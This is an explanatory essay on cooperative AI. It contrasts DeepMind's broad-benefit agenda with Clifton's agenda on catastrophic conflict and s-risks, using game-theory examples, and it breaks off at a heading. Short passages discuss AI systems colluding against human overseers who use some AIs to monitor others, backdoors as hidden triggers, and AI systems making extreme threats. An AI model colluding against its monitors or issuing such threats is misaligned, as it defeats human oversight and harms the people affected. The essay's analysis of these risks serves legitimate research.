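# Cooperative AI: a general social benefit or a way to prevent catastrophic AI conflict

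## The basic ideas: cooperation, bargaining and catastrophic risk

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) defines cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Researchers in the field build software agents that can cooperate, design tools that help people cooperate with each other, and study why cooperation breaks down. Much of their vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose.

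People support cooperative AI for different reasons. Some want it to help with all kinds of cooperation problems, from driving in heavy traffic to preparing for pandemics. Dafoe and colleagues, most of them then at the AI laboratory DeepMind, set out this broad-benefit aim. Others think the field's most important task is to prevent catastrophic conflict involving powerful AI systems. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is the main research agenda for this conflict-reduction aim.

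Four organisations matter to the history. DeepMind is Google's AI research laboratory. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Clifton's agenda, is a UK charity that studies how to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering from advanced AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a charity that funds research on the cooperative skills of advanced AI systems. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss grant-making nonprofit that began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, and later took its present name.

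The two aims overlap in people and ideas. CAIF's trustees include Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who helped write the 2020 DeepMind agenda, and Jesse Clifton, who now works at Macroscopic. Macroscopic has given grants to both CLR and CAIF, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Both agendas draw on the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states go to war, and Clifton notes that his interests overlap with Dafoe's earlier agenda on AI governance.

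### Joint welfare and mixed motives

Joint welfare is how well the parties to an interaction do as a group. How hard it is to improve depends largely on how much their interests align.

Two people carrying a table through a doorway have a pure common interest. Whatever helps one helps the other, and their only difficulty is to coordinate. Two chess players are in pure conflict, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. The buyer and seller of a used car are in a mixed-motive situation, where their interests partly agree and partly clash. Both gain from a sale at any price between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay, but within that range every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer.

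Games of pure conflict, such as chess, are rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually ends pure conflict altogether, because two of the three can typically gain by working together, even if only against the third.

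### Equilibrium and Pareto improvement

Common interest does not guarantee cooperation. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which scholars of international politics have used to model arms races. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to disarm or arm. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A arms** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

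If B disarms, A gets 1 by disarming and 1.5 by arming. If B arms, A gets −0.5 by disarming and 0 by arming. A does better by arming in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both arm and each gets 0. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Yet if both disarmed, each would get 1. This would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A higher total payoff is not enough. If A alone disarmed, the total would rise from 0 to 1, but A would be worse off.

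Clifton distinguishes two incentives to defect. Greed is the extra payoff from defecting against a partner who cooperates, here 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Fear is the loss avoided by defecting against a partner who defects, here also 0.5. More information would not remove either incentive, because both states already know every number in the table. A binding conditional promise would lead both to cooperate. If A can commit to disarm if and only if B disarms, B gets 1 by disarming and 0 otherwise, so B disarms.

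### Bargaining over a surplus of 10

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both parties want to reach the same cooperative outcome. In other situations, there are often several cooperative outcomes, and the parties disagree about which to choose.

Suppose company A owns warehouses and company B owns delivery vans. If they shared them for a year, the companies would earn $10 million more in total than they would separately. Each uses an AI agent to negotiate the contract, and each agent can either insist on $7 million of the extra money for its company or be willing to compromise. If both are willing to compromise, they split the extra money equally. If only one insists, the other gives way and takes $3 million. If both insist, there is no contract.

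| | B's agent compromises | B's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent compromises** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **A's agent insists** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

All three agreements are Pareto improvements over no contract, but no move from one agreement to another is, since whatever A gains B loses. This is a bargaining problem, a situation in which several agreements would benefit both parties but the parties have opposed preferences over them. The two unequal splits are Nash equilibria, but the equal split is not, because either agent could get 7 instead of 5 by insisting while the other compromises. The game has the same structure as Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

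Even capable negotiators can lose the whole 10. Clifton takes three possible explanations from Fearon's work on war, and they also apply to contracts. The first is private information. Only A knows how badly it needs the vans, and its agent has a reason to exaggerate how willing A is to walk away. The second is a commitment problem, since B may doubt that A will keep to the terms once the vans are on the road. The third is that the stakes may be impossible to divide.

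Indivisible stakes are the weakest explanation, according to an argument Clifton adapts from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries want a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and a war would cost each side *c*. Fighting is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trusted a simulator that picked the winner with the same odds, they could let it award the territory. Their expected gains would then be *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, because neither would bear the cost of war. That leaves private information and commitment problems, both of which AI researchers can study.

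Now suppose that each company also loses 1,000 if talks break down, perhaps because each agent controls systems that can wreck the other's business and has threatened to use them. The contract is still worth 10, and the possible splits are the same, but a breakdown now costs the two companies 2,010 in total, which is the lost surplus of 10 plus 1,000 each.

If research cut the chance of a breakdown from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, it would be worth 0.1 per negotiation in the ordinary case and 20.1 in the destructive case, so it would take 201 ordinary negotiations to match a single destructive one. This is why one research field can serve both aims. Supporters of the broad-benefit aim can favour work on honest communication and binding agreements because it helps in a very large number of ordinary negotiations, while supporters of the conflict-reduction aim can favour the same work because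 it helps in the few destructive ones. Which total benefit is larger depends on how often each case occurs and how much the research helps in each.

The comparison also assumes a fixed chance of breakdown, which higher stakes should change. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each agent insists at random, just often enough that the other gains nothing by changing its behaviour. In the ordinary case, each agent insists 40 per cent of the time, and talks fail 16 per cent of the time. When each side loses 1,000 if talks fail, each agent insists about 0.2 per cent of the time, and talks fail about four times in a million. The expected loss is then smaller than in the ordinary case. Dafoe and colleagues appeal to a similar effect when they observe that leaders with nuclear weapons have become much less aggressive towards each other.

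The worry is that even cautious agents could end up in catastrophic conflict. An agent may misjudge what the other side will accept, or commit to a threat before learning that the other side has done the same. Clifton adds that powerful AI systems and their operators may not behave like the rational players of game theory.

### How agents learn to cooperate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is one of the field's main experimental methods. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to collect more reward over time. When several programs learn in the same environment, each one's reward depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing as they learn. In the surplus example, a researcher could set each agent's reward equal to its company's share and let the pair negotiate thousands of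 times. The pair might settle into a habit where A's agent insists and B's gives way. A second pair, trained separately, might settle into the opposite habit. If the researcher then paired the first A agent with the second B agent, both would insist and the talks would fail, although each agent had done well in training. By 2020 the method's best-known successes were in contests such as Go and StarCraft II. Dafoe and colleagues noted that two opponents in such contests have no opportunity to learn how to cooperate. Researchers were by then turning to games of common interest, such as the card game Hanabi, and to mixed-motive games of alliance, such as Diplomacy.

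### Catastrophic risks and the far future

In the conflict-reduction literature, a loss of 1,000 represents a much larger loss. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the long-run course of civilisation. Clifton uses a definition by Holden Karnofsky, who compared the change to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term covers both a single general-purpose agent and a set of narrow, powerful tools used by humans, and Clifton thinks that catastrophic failures of cooperation could arise with either. He also suggests that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable.

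The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to destroy most of what it could have become, with no chance of recovery. Extinction is the usual example. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a conference talk, originally defined this as severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. A later note on the same page measures significance against the suffering one would expect in the future anyway.

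The talk presents s-risks as the worst class of existential risks, but adds that an s-risk could be realised without an existential catastrophe. For example, a future universe might be one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might say that civilisation had reached its full potential, in which case the outcome would not be an existential catastrophe.

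Suffering on this scale requires that artificial minds can suffer or that life spreads far beyond Earth. It could happen without cruelty if, for example, people created sentient programs that could not communicate their distress. It could also result from failed bargaining, since agents competing for the same resources may resort to threats and harm even if they all regard suffering as bad. The speaker conceded that scale alone does not make s-risks the top priority, because it also matters how likely they are, how preventable they are and how much work is already under way.

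Longtermists give great weight to effects on the far future when setting priorities. Downside-focused people give priority to preventing very bad outcomes, above all great suffering, over securing very good ones. Many longtermists are not downside-focused and work to prevent extinction mainly because they hope for a flourishing future. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) leans toward the downside-focused view. According to its *About us* page, its staff believe that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering.

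The difference can change which measures seem useful. The 2017 talk includes a toy case in which engineers ensure that a superintelligent AI shuts down after 1,000 years. This would do little against extinction, which could happen long before the shutdown, but it would prevent suffering from lasting beyond the shutdown.

### Dual-use skills

Better cooperative skills do not always make conflict less likely. Some are dual-use, which means they help agents cooperate but also help them deceive, threaten or exclude others. An agent that understands its partner well can use that knowledge to propose a contract the partner will like or to find the partner's weaknesses. Similarly, the ability to make binding promises makes agreement easier, but an agent may also be able to bind itself to a threat. In the destructive version of the surplus example, such an agent can demand 9 of the 10 and leave the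 other side to choose between 1 and a loss of 1,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore favours differential progress, meaning research that advances skills which reliably raise social welfare faster than it advances dual-use ones.

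## The case for cooperative AI as a general social benefit

In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues finished the main statement of the broad-benefit aim, which they wrote for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Seven of the eight authors were affiliated with DeepMind. The eighth, Allan Dafoe, had studied great-power politics and was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

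Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Cooperation problems occur at every scale, from two drivers at a junction to governments preparing for a pandemic.
2. These problems share a structure, so researchers can study them with one set of concepts.
3. AI systems will play a growing part in them, both as agents that act for people and as tools that people use to deal with each other.
4. Research can improve general cooperative skill, and AI researchers have so far given it too little attention.

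They conclude that AI researchers should make cooperation an explicit goal early on. People often cooperate by following inherited conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. If companies deploy large numbers of AI systems that follow poor conventions, later, better systems may have to follow them too.

To support the claim of neglect, Dafoe and colleagues counted citations. They used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent situations by whether the parties' interests agreed, clashed or were mixed. When machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers cited multi-agent work, around 10 to 15 per cent of those citations went to papers on pure conflict. The share was 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that keywords are only a rough guide to what a paper studies. They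 also offer an explanation for the imbalance other than neglect, which is that two-player games of pure conflict are unusually easy to analyse. A program can compute an optimal strategy efficiently, and that strategy guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does.

### Four capabilities on the road

The paper divides cooperative skill into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Self-driving cars would benefit from all four.

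Understanding means predicting what others will do, often by working out their beliefs and preferences. A self-driving car should predict whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed it, and whether another driver is urgently trying to cross several lanes. Dafoe and colleagues use a small game to show how a failure of understanding can leave both people worse off. Two researchers, here called Ana and Ben, each choose between problem C and problem D. Ben prefers C whatever Ana does, while Ana mainly wants to work on the same problem as Ben. She gets 1 if they choose the same problem, 0 if she is alone on D and −0.1 if she is alone on C. If *q* is the chance that Ben picks C, she expects *q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) from C and 1 − *q* from D, so C is better for her only when *q* is above about 0.52. If she misjudges him and picks D, she gets 0 and he gets 0.5, although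 both would have got 1 if they had both chosen C.

Communication matters when the parties know each other's preferences but still have to settle on a plan. A car may need to read a police officer's wave, explain to the cars behind why it is idling in a narrow car park, or warn them of debris. The paper's example is the Stag Hunt. Each hunter gets 1 if both hunt stag, −1.2 for hunting stag alone, and 0 for hunting hare whatever the other does. Each must therefore be about 55 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag before choosing it, and two hunters who expect each other to hunt hare will both do so. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both will hunt stag, and the speaker has no reason to break her word. Communication helps less when interests conflict. In Chicken, a driver who hears that the other intends to go straight can pretend not to have heard.

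Commitment is the ability to make promises that others can rely on. Suppose car A wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Car B would make room, but only if A won't stay in B's lane. If A cannot commit to moving on, B may refuse, and both lose. Contracts, reputations and hardware can provide the assurance B needs. For hardware, Dafoe and colleagues mention tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors, which would show who did what in an accident.

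Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that shape everyone's choices. For drivers, they could include a congestion charge that AI helps to calculate, or a navigation app that spreads traffic across routes so well that each driver has a reason to follow it. Some institutions work by linking otherwise separate encounters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player who defects on a cooperative partner gains 0.5. If the partner then never cooperates again, the defector loses 1 in every later round. If each round has a one-in-three chance of being followed by another, the expected number of later rounds is 0.5, so the gain and the loss are equal. If the chance is higher, cooperating is the better choice. A reputation system can give drivers a similar reason to behave well even if they never meet again.

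### From traffic to pandemics

The paper's second example is pandemic preparedness. By late 2020 COVID-19 had killed more than a million people, and the paper puts the economic damage in the tens of trillions of dollars. Governments had much to gain from developing vaccines together, sharing data on outbreaks, pooling medical supplies and keeping supply chains open.

Dafoe and colleagues apply the same four capabilities to governments. Governments need to understand each other well enough to agree on who pays, although some face more harm than others and some can afford more. They need to communicate reliably about things they may prefer to hide, such as a new outbreak or a weak health system. Their commitments to share supplies have to hold during a crisis, when the pressure to keep everything at home is greatest. They also need institutions with the technical competence to do the work and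 enough legitimacy for states with conflicting interests to accept them.

The driving example shows what researchers could work on soon, and the pandemic example shows how much is at stake globally. The pandemic appears in a list of problems that could cost trillions of dollars or kill millions of people, alongside nuclear war and disarmament, climate change, and global commerce. The authors say these problems "will not immediately be the focal problems" of the field, but mention them to indicate how large the benefits of better cooperation could eventually be. The broad-benefit case therefore already includes preventing war, but the authors do not ask researchers to put it ahead of everything else.

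### The name and the boundary

Much of this research already had names, such as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory". Dafoe and colleagues wanted a name that would remind researchers of the work's goal. They point out that AI safety and fairness are also named after their goals, and that "artificial intelligence" began as an aspiration.

The authors feared that "cooperative AI" would blur into aligned, trustworthy or beneficial AI, since an attractive name can be applied to anything that sounds good. They therefore asked for a precise scope and defined the field by joint welfare. This definition sets a boundary, but it leaves open how to weigh one party's gain against another's, as in the choice between the 5–5 and 7–3 splits in the earlier contract example.

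The most important boundary is between cooperative AI and AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system want what the people in charge of it intend. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, because the human's preferences take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems between two or more people or organisations whose preferences all count, and it takes those preferences as given. Two AI agents could each be perfectly aligned with their owners and still fail to negotiate a deal that both owners would have welcomed.

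### The *Nature* commentary

In May 2021 Dafoe and three of his co-authors, joined by Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, made the case to a wider scientific audience in *Nature*. Their commentary, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, also announced the new Cooperative AI Foundation.

According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), Larson and five colleagues argued that assistants and recommendation algorithms already deal with billions of people every day while understanding little about them. They warned that as AI spreads through roads, financial markets, communications and security, systems that engage badly with people will fail to deliver their promised benefits and could seriously damage personal and social relationships. They thought other kinds of AI research were unlikely to produce cooperative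 intelligence as a by-product, so they called for more work on cooperative games and complex social settings, on norms, and on tools that help people cooperate.

The University of Waterloo's *AI Institute Member, Kate Larson* (2021) reports that they also compared AI development with child development. An infant's brain does not develop fully without social interaction, and they expected progress towards socially valuable AI to stall similarly unless researchers prioritised cooperation. The comparison is weak evidence, since machines need not develop as infants do.

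The commentary covers cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and between people who use AI. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but gave his personal view in his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought that success in any of these areas would probably make the world better. He was most hopeful about helping people cooperate with each other, where he saw the most room for improvement. He was less sure about multi-agent reinforcement learning, the method the commentary favoured for cooperation between AI systems, and suggested that it might be better to train a large language model first and then use human judgements to make it cooperative.

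### Harms from better cooperation

Cooperation benefits those who take part but can harm others. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of criminals who use cryptocurrencies and dark-web reputation systems to trade with strangers. Firms that collude on prices are also cooperating, at their customers' expense. Some researchers in economics and law think pricing algorithms could make collusion more likely even if the firms never communicate. Because of such harms, societies forbid many kinds of cooperation, including between students in an exam.

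Research on cooperation may also make agents better at coercion, since many of the skills serve both purposes. An agent that learns to negotiate, for example, has to learn to seem honest and to detect lies. Coercion is hard to remove altogether because much cooperation relies on it. A contract works partly because each side accepts a penalty for breaking it. The authors also think rivalry between groups has been one of the great drivers of cooperation within them, so a training method that copies this process may teach agents to fight as well as to cooperate.

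Their answer is a hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm. They support it in three ways:

- Greater cooperation helps the cooperators directly, whereas harm to outsiders is a side effect.
- Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, as when two chess players both train.
- In biological and human history, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

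None of these arguments is conclusive. A side effect can be larger than the main effect, and Dafoe and colleagues accept that the balance will depend on the social context. They also say that the cancelling argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive capabilities they rely on deterrence, which has to work every time if a single failure would be catastrophic. The hypothesis also applies only if the gains are widely shared, so it is little reassurance to people who have no skilled AI negotiators when their rivals do.

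The authors also ask which skills help cooperation more than coercion, because differential progress means prioritizing those skills. They suggest that one may be the ability to make contracts, because contracts bind only parties who consent.

### Does skill in traffic carry over to arms control?

The broad-benefit case is strongest if progress on small problems also helps with large ones. Some of the difficulties are certainly alike, such as slow communication. A warning about debris on the road is useless if it reaches the car behind too late. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and the United States and the Soviet Union later set up a hotline to communicate faster.

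A system trained on one problem may perform poorly on another, even when the two share a common difficulty. Dafoe and colleagues report that self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction. Traffic and arms control differ far more than these two driving situations do. Drivers face similar situations many times a day, under laws that police and courts enforce. Arms negotiators meet rarely, hide much of what they know, and have no court that can reliably compel a great power to keep its word.

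More skill may even make cooperation harder in some settings. Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. In the last round, cooperating can't bring any later reward, so both will defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who reason less far ahead may cooperate for most of the game. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people sometimes contributed more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly.

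The paper's best evidence that cooperation can be a general skill is human history. According to the paper, people started with a narrow and brittle ability to cooperate and developed one that now extends to personal disputes, cross-border pollution and arms control. This suggests that general cooperative intelligence is possible, but it does not show that an AI system could acquire it by learning to drive. The paper contains no experiment that tests transfer between such different problems.

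Tools may transfer between settings more easily than an individual agent's skills. Dafoe and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that let data owners permit one narrow use of their data and otherwise keep it private. Medical researchers could use them to study many patients' records without seeing the records. In principle, inspectors could use related methods to check compliance with a treaty without learning a state's other secrets. Someone would still have to adapt the method and persuade the states to accept it, but no AI agent would have to apply habits from one setting in the other.

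### Breadth and priorities

A field that includes self-driving cars, auctions, translation software and pandemic treaties may lack clear priorities. Dafoe and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their scope is "overly expansive". They reply that a research field is a bet on which conversations will be productive. Biology is in some sense applied chemistry, but nobody thinks this makes a separate field of biology unnecessary. They think researchers on cooperation lacked a common goal, a shared theory and vocabulary, and regular contact with the social and natural scientists who study the same problems.

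This explains why the topics belong in one field, but it does not rank them. The authors do want less work on contests and more on mixed-motive situations, especially bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment. They also cite James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions is both harder and more important than cooperating under existing ones. A funder with one grant to award still could not tell from this whether to support better congestion pricing or research on how nuclear powers bargain. Shah reached a similar view of the commentary in 2021. He supported its goals and was most excited about working out which research bets would achieve them.

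The lack of a ranking of problems matters less if the same research helps with all of them, because a funder could then choose the work that is easiest to do well. If skills transfer poorly between problems, the funder has to decide which ones matter most, and the broad-benefit case includes no method for deciding.

### Dafoe's later version of the case

Dafoe later moved to DeepMind, where he became director of frontier safety and governance. He also helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation. He restated the case in a personal capacity in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, released in 2025.

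This time Dafoe started from alignment. Suppose developers have solved only 90 per cent of the problem, so their systems behave as intended only within certain limits. If the world's governments coordinated well, they could keep AI within those limits. Now suppose developers have solved alignment completely, but the great powers remain rivals. Each could build powerful systems that serve it faithfully against the others, and a devastating war would still be possible. Dafoe concludes that alignment is not sufficient for a good outcome and, as a deliberately strong claim, that it may not be necessary. The stronger claim assumes far more global coordination than any research on AI has produced.

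Great-power conflict had been one item in a list in 2020, but it now came near the front of the argument. Dafoe still described cooperative AI as a "portfolio bet" on many problems. One of his examples was ordinary bargaining, in which people hold back information because the other side could exploit it. Two parties could put their AI delegates in a sealed box and let out only a proposed deal or the news that there was none. Another example was the Habermas Machine, a DeepMind system that summarises people's political views and drafts a statement they can all support. Dafoe said it drafted better statements than the people the researchers had hired for comparison.

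Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, doubted that any of this needed special effort. He argued that companies already have a reason to teach agents to cooperate, because an agent that can't will be bad at its job. Dafoe agreed that some cooperative skill would develop by default, a softer position than the one in the *Nature* commentary. He described the research as a bet that early investment will make AI systems more cooperative by the time they become powerful. Its value then depends on how far it gets ahead of what companies would develop anyway, and on whether anything important happens before they catch up.

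Some people expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at most tasks, to be so good at cooperation that it solves global coordination problems. Dafoe attributed this argument to Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. If they are right, there is little need for a separate field of cooperative AI. Dafoe has doubts. People share a biology and much of a culture, and can often guess what others want, whereas AI systems might have goals that are unfamiliar to each other. AI systems might also contain backdoors, hidden triggers that completely change how they behave, so one side could inspect the other's system and still not know whether to trust it.

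Later evidence gives some support to the view that individual ability does not automatically bring cooperative ability. In *CooperBench* (2026), AI coding agents working together performed much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. Because the study tested teammates on programming tasks, using models available by January 2026, it provides little evidence of how more advanced agents would bargain on behalf of rivals.

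Wiblin also observed that current chatbots already seem cooperative. Dafoe replied that they are nice, which is different from being cooperative. Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate wants it to represent them faithfully and not give things away. Cooperative skill is the ability of two such agents to find a deal that benefits both owners.

The objection Dafoe took most seriously comes from AI safety. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use some systems to watch others, and systems that are good at cooperating might collude against their human overseers. He told 80,000 Hours that this was probably one of the biggest downsides of the research. By his account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, have argued for first building AI that is brilliant at subjects such as materials science but naive about people, because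 humans could manage it more easily. Dafoe thinks rapid technical progress would then bring disruptions faster than societies could agree on how to handle them. He wants the field to examine this disagreement before it commits too much money and time to one side.

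## The case for concentrating on catastrophic conflict between AI systems

Supporters of the conflict-reduction aim prioritize the disputes that could do the most damage. Clifton published his agenda in January 2020, eleven months before Dafoe and colleagues finished their paper.

The agenda aims to prevent "cooperation failures", Clifton's term for a broad class of potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in interactions among parties that have transformative AI. An outcome is inefficient if another possible outcome would leave at least one party better off and none worse off. The class includes destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over a long period, such as arms races. Coercion is included because carrying out a threat usually hurts both sides. The target suffers the harm, and the threatener uses resources to inflict it and may face retaliation.

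Scholars in many fields had studied cooperation between people, but Clifton thought it could work differently with AI. AI systems may differ from people in how well they can make credible commitments, model each other, and alter themselves or design successors. Some of these differences could make cooperation easier. In 2004 Tennenholtz showed that two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if they play only once. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so neither player gains by submitting a different program. But the ability to make credible commitments can also be used for harm.

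### Five causes of conflict

Clifton later wrote an overview of research on multi-agent systems for the Center on Long-Term Risk. It lists five things that could draw intelligent agents into a conflict that leaves them all worse off.

One is private information about strength or resolve. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 10, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong country beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time, and countries of equal strength have even odds. A strong country that doesn't know its opponent's strength therefore expects to win 70 per cent of the time. If war costs each side *c*, a strong country expects to gain 7 − *c* from fighting. Mediators cannot rely on asking each country how strong it is, because a weak one would exaggerate. A settlement that always keeps the peace must therefore give each side at least 7 − *c*. With 10 to share, this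 is possible only if *c* is at least 2.

Clifton cites a general result of this kind by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who showed that a peaceful settlement exists if and only if war is costly enough. The result is less reassuring about the most destructive wars than it seems, because it assumes that both sides know what war would cost and agree on how strength affects the odds of winning. Clifton expects the costs to be private information too, and he sees no obvious way for the parties to agree on the odds without starting another round of bargaining.

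Conflict can also start because one side cannot commit to an agreement. A country that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future power, but its neighbours have little reason to believe it and may attack while they still can. Some historians explain the Peloponnesian War this way, as Sparta's attempt to stop the rise of Athens. An AI system that is about to gain much more computing power could give its rivals the same reason to attack.

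Agents may also come into conflict because one misreads the other's actions and punishes a defection that never happened. The Soviet Union might have done this when its warning system falsely detected a nuclear launch and the officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether it was real. The danger depends on how harshly agents punish. If two cooperating agents will stop forever after one apparent defection, and each round has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance that they are still cooperating after 100 rounds is about 37 per cent. Clifton calls this kind of punishment extremely dangerous and suggests training agents to use more forgiving punishments.

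Agents may also make incompatible commitments. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has a reason to do it first. If both do it at once, they crash. Clifton, following Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk's current agenda on bargaining describes how two AI systems could fall into one. Each locks a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and it takes time for either to verify what the other has done. By the time they find out, their successors are already committed to demands that add up to 120 per cent. Each system could have promised to back down if the demands clashed, but a rival that knew about the promise could have exploited it by demanding more.

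Greater transparency could make commitment races better or worse. Countries that monitor each other can notice a doomsday device before anyone finishes building it. But transparency can also encourage commitments, since a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

The remaining cause is a lack of interest in agreement, or even a wish to harm. People sometimes value harming others for its own sake, and evolution may have favoured this because it helped them punish rivals, show resolve, gain a relative advantage or strengthen their own group. In his Center on Long-Term Risk overview, Clifton warns that some ways of training AI systems, particularly having many agents learn by competing with each other, may create similar pressures. He leaves open how such preferences could cause suffering on a vast scale.

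An AI system perfectly aligned with its owner could still enter a conflict because of private information, commitment problems, misread actions or incompatible commitments. Capable human leaders have led their countries into war for the same reasons. A wish to harm could come from failed alignment, but an aligned system could also get it from a malicious owner.

Clifton concludes that intelligence may not be enough to avoid conflict. Game theorists can show that even fully rational players may end up fighting because of private information, commitment problems or misread actions. Conflict between advanced AI systems is therefore possible, but these results give little indication of how likely it is. Clifton acknowledges that "some very smart people disagree" with him about the likelihood, and the overview simply assumes that the risk is high enough to matter.

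### How important it is, and to whom

Conflict matters so much to people who want to prevent s-risks because threats can give an AI system a reason to create suffering. A threatener looks for whatever the target most wants to avoid, so if the target is an AI system that represents people who care about the suffering of others, the most effective threat may be to create suffering. An AI system that is merely indifferent to people has no such reason. In the Center on Long-Term Risk overview, Clifton describes catastrophic conflict, together with preferences that lead to it, as one of the most plausible ways in which astronomical suffering could come about.

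Clifton also gives reasons for other longtermists to care. Conflict between powerful AI systems could cause human extinction directly or make other existential risks worse. It could also waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. He concedes that the work is "more clearly important by downside-focused lights" than on more mainstream longtermist views.

Whether conflict between AI systems deserves priority depends partly on values, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system indifferent to people causes extinction, and a 1 per cent chance that a conflict between AI systems causes astronomical suffering. Indifference is then ten times the greater concern for someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, while conflict is ten times the greater concern for someone who thinks the suffering would be 100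 times worse than extinction. These two people could agree on every fact about AI and still choose different research. A longtermist who thinks the outcomes are equally bad would need to think conflict much more likely, or much easier to prevent, before giving it priority.

### Could the problem wait?

Clifton supports the case for importance with a claim about neglect. When he wrote the overview, very few researchers outside CLR were doing technical work to stop misaligned AI from causing large amounts of suffering, and he did not expect this to change. Compared with alignment, there was also very little work on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between aligned systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since begun to fund work on cooperation, so this second gap is now smaller. (He also suggested that preventing catastrophic conflict might be easier than improving cooperation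 in general.)

The neglect of a problem is a weaker reason to work on it now if someone else will be able to solve it later. People with aligned AI assistants would be better able than today's researchers to design systems that cooperate, and highly intelligent systems might work out how to cooperate by themselves. On this view, researchers should align the first powerful systems and leave the problem of cooperation to them. Dafoe faced a similar objection to the broad-benefit aim.

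Clifton accepts that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate and that people with aligned assistants could do this work better. In the Center on Long-Term Risk overview he gives five reasons to start anyway:

- Alignment may fail early, so people may never have aligned assistants to help them. They would then still want to prevent the worst results of failed cooperation, such as extreme threats.
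- If the first systems are aligned, they will have to bargain with each other over the design of their successors. Their developers need to understand bargaining well enough not to lock in behaviour that makes later agreements impossible.
- Developers may not build a series of increasingly capable assistants at all. If they can reach very capable AI in one rapid step, competition may push them to do so, and people would have to solve most of the problem without AI help.
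- The successors may find themselves in a fast and competitive environment that leaves little time to work on cooperation.
- Knowing the limits of cooperation would help people plan now. It could show, for instance, how long several rival AI systems are likely to coexist and how much they would lose through failed bargaining.

The argument about successors is the strongest, because it applies even if alignment goes well. It mainly supports learning enough to avoid irreversible mistakes, which is a smaller task than solving bargaining in advance. The argument about early failure works only if there is a way to keep a misaligned system from making terrible threats, and Clifton admits that this could be harder than preventing the misalignment. The arguments about rapid progress and lack of time depend on forecasts of AI development, so people who expect a gradual transition will find them less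 convincing.

### Surrogate goals

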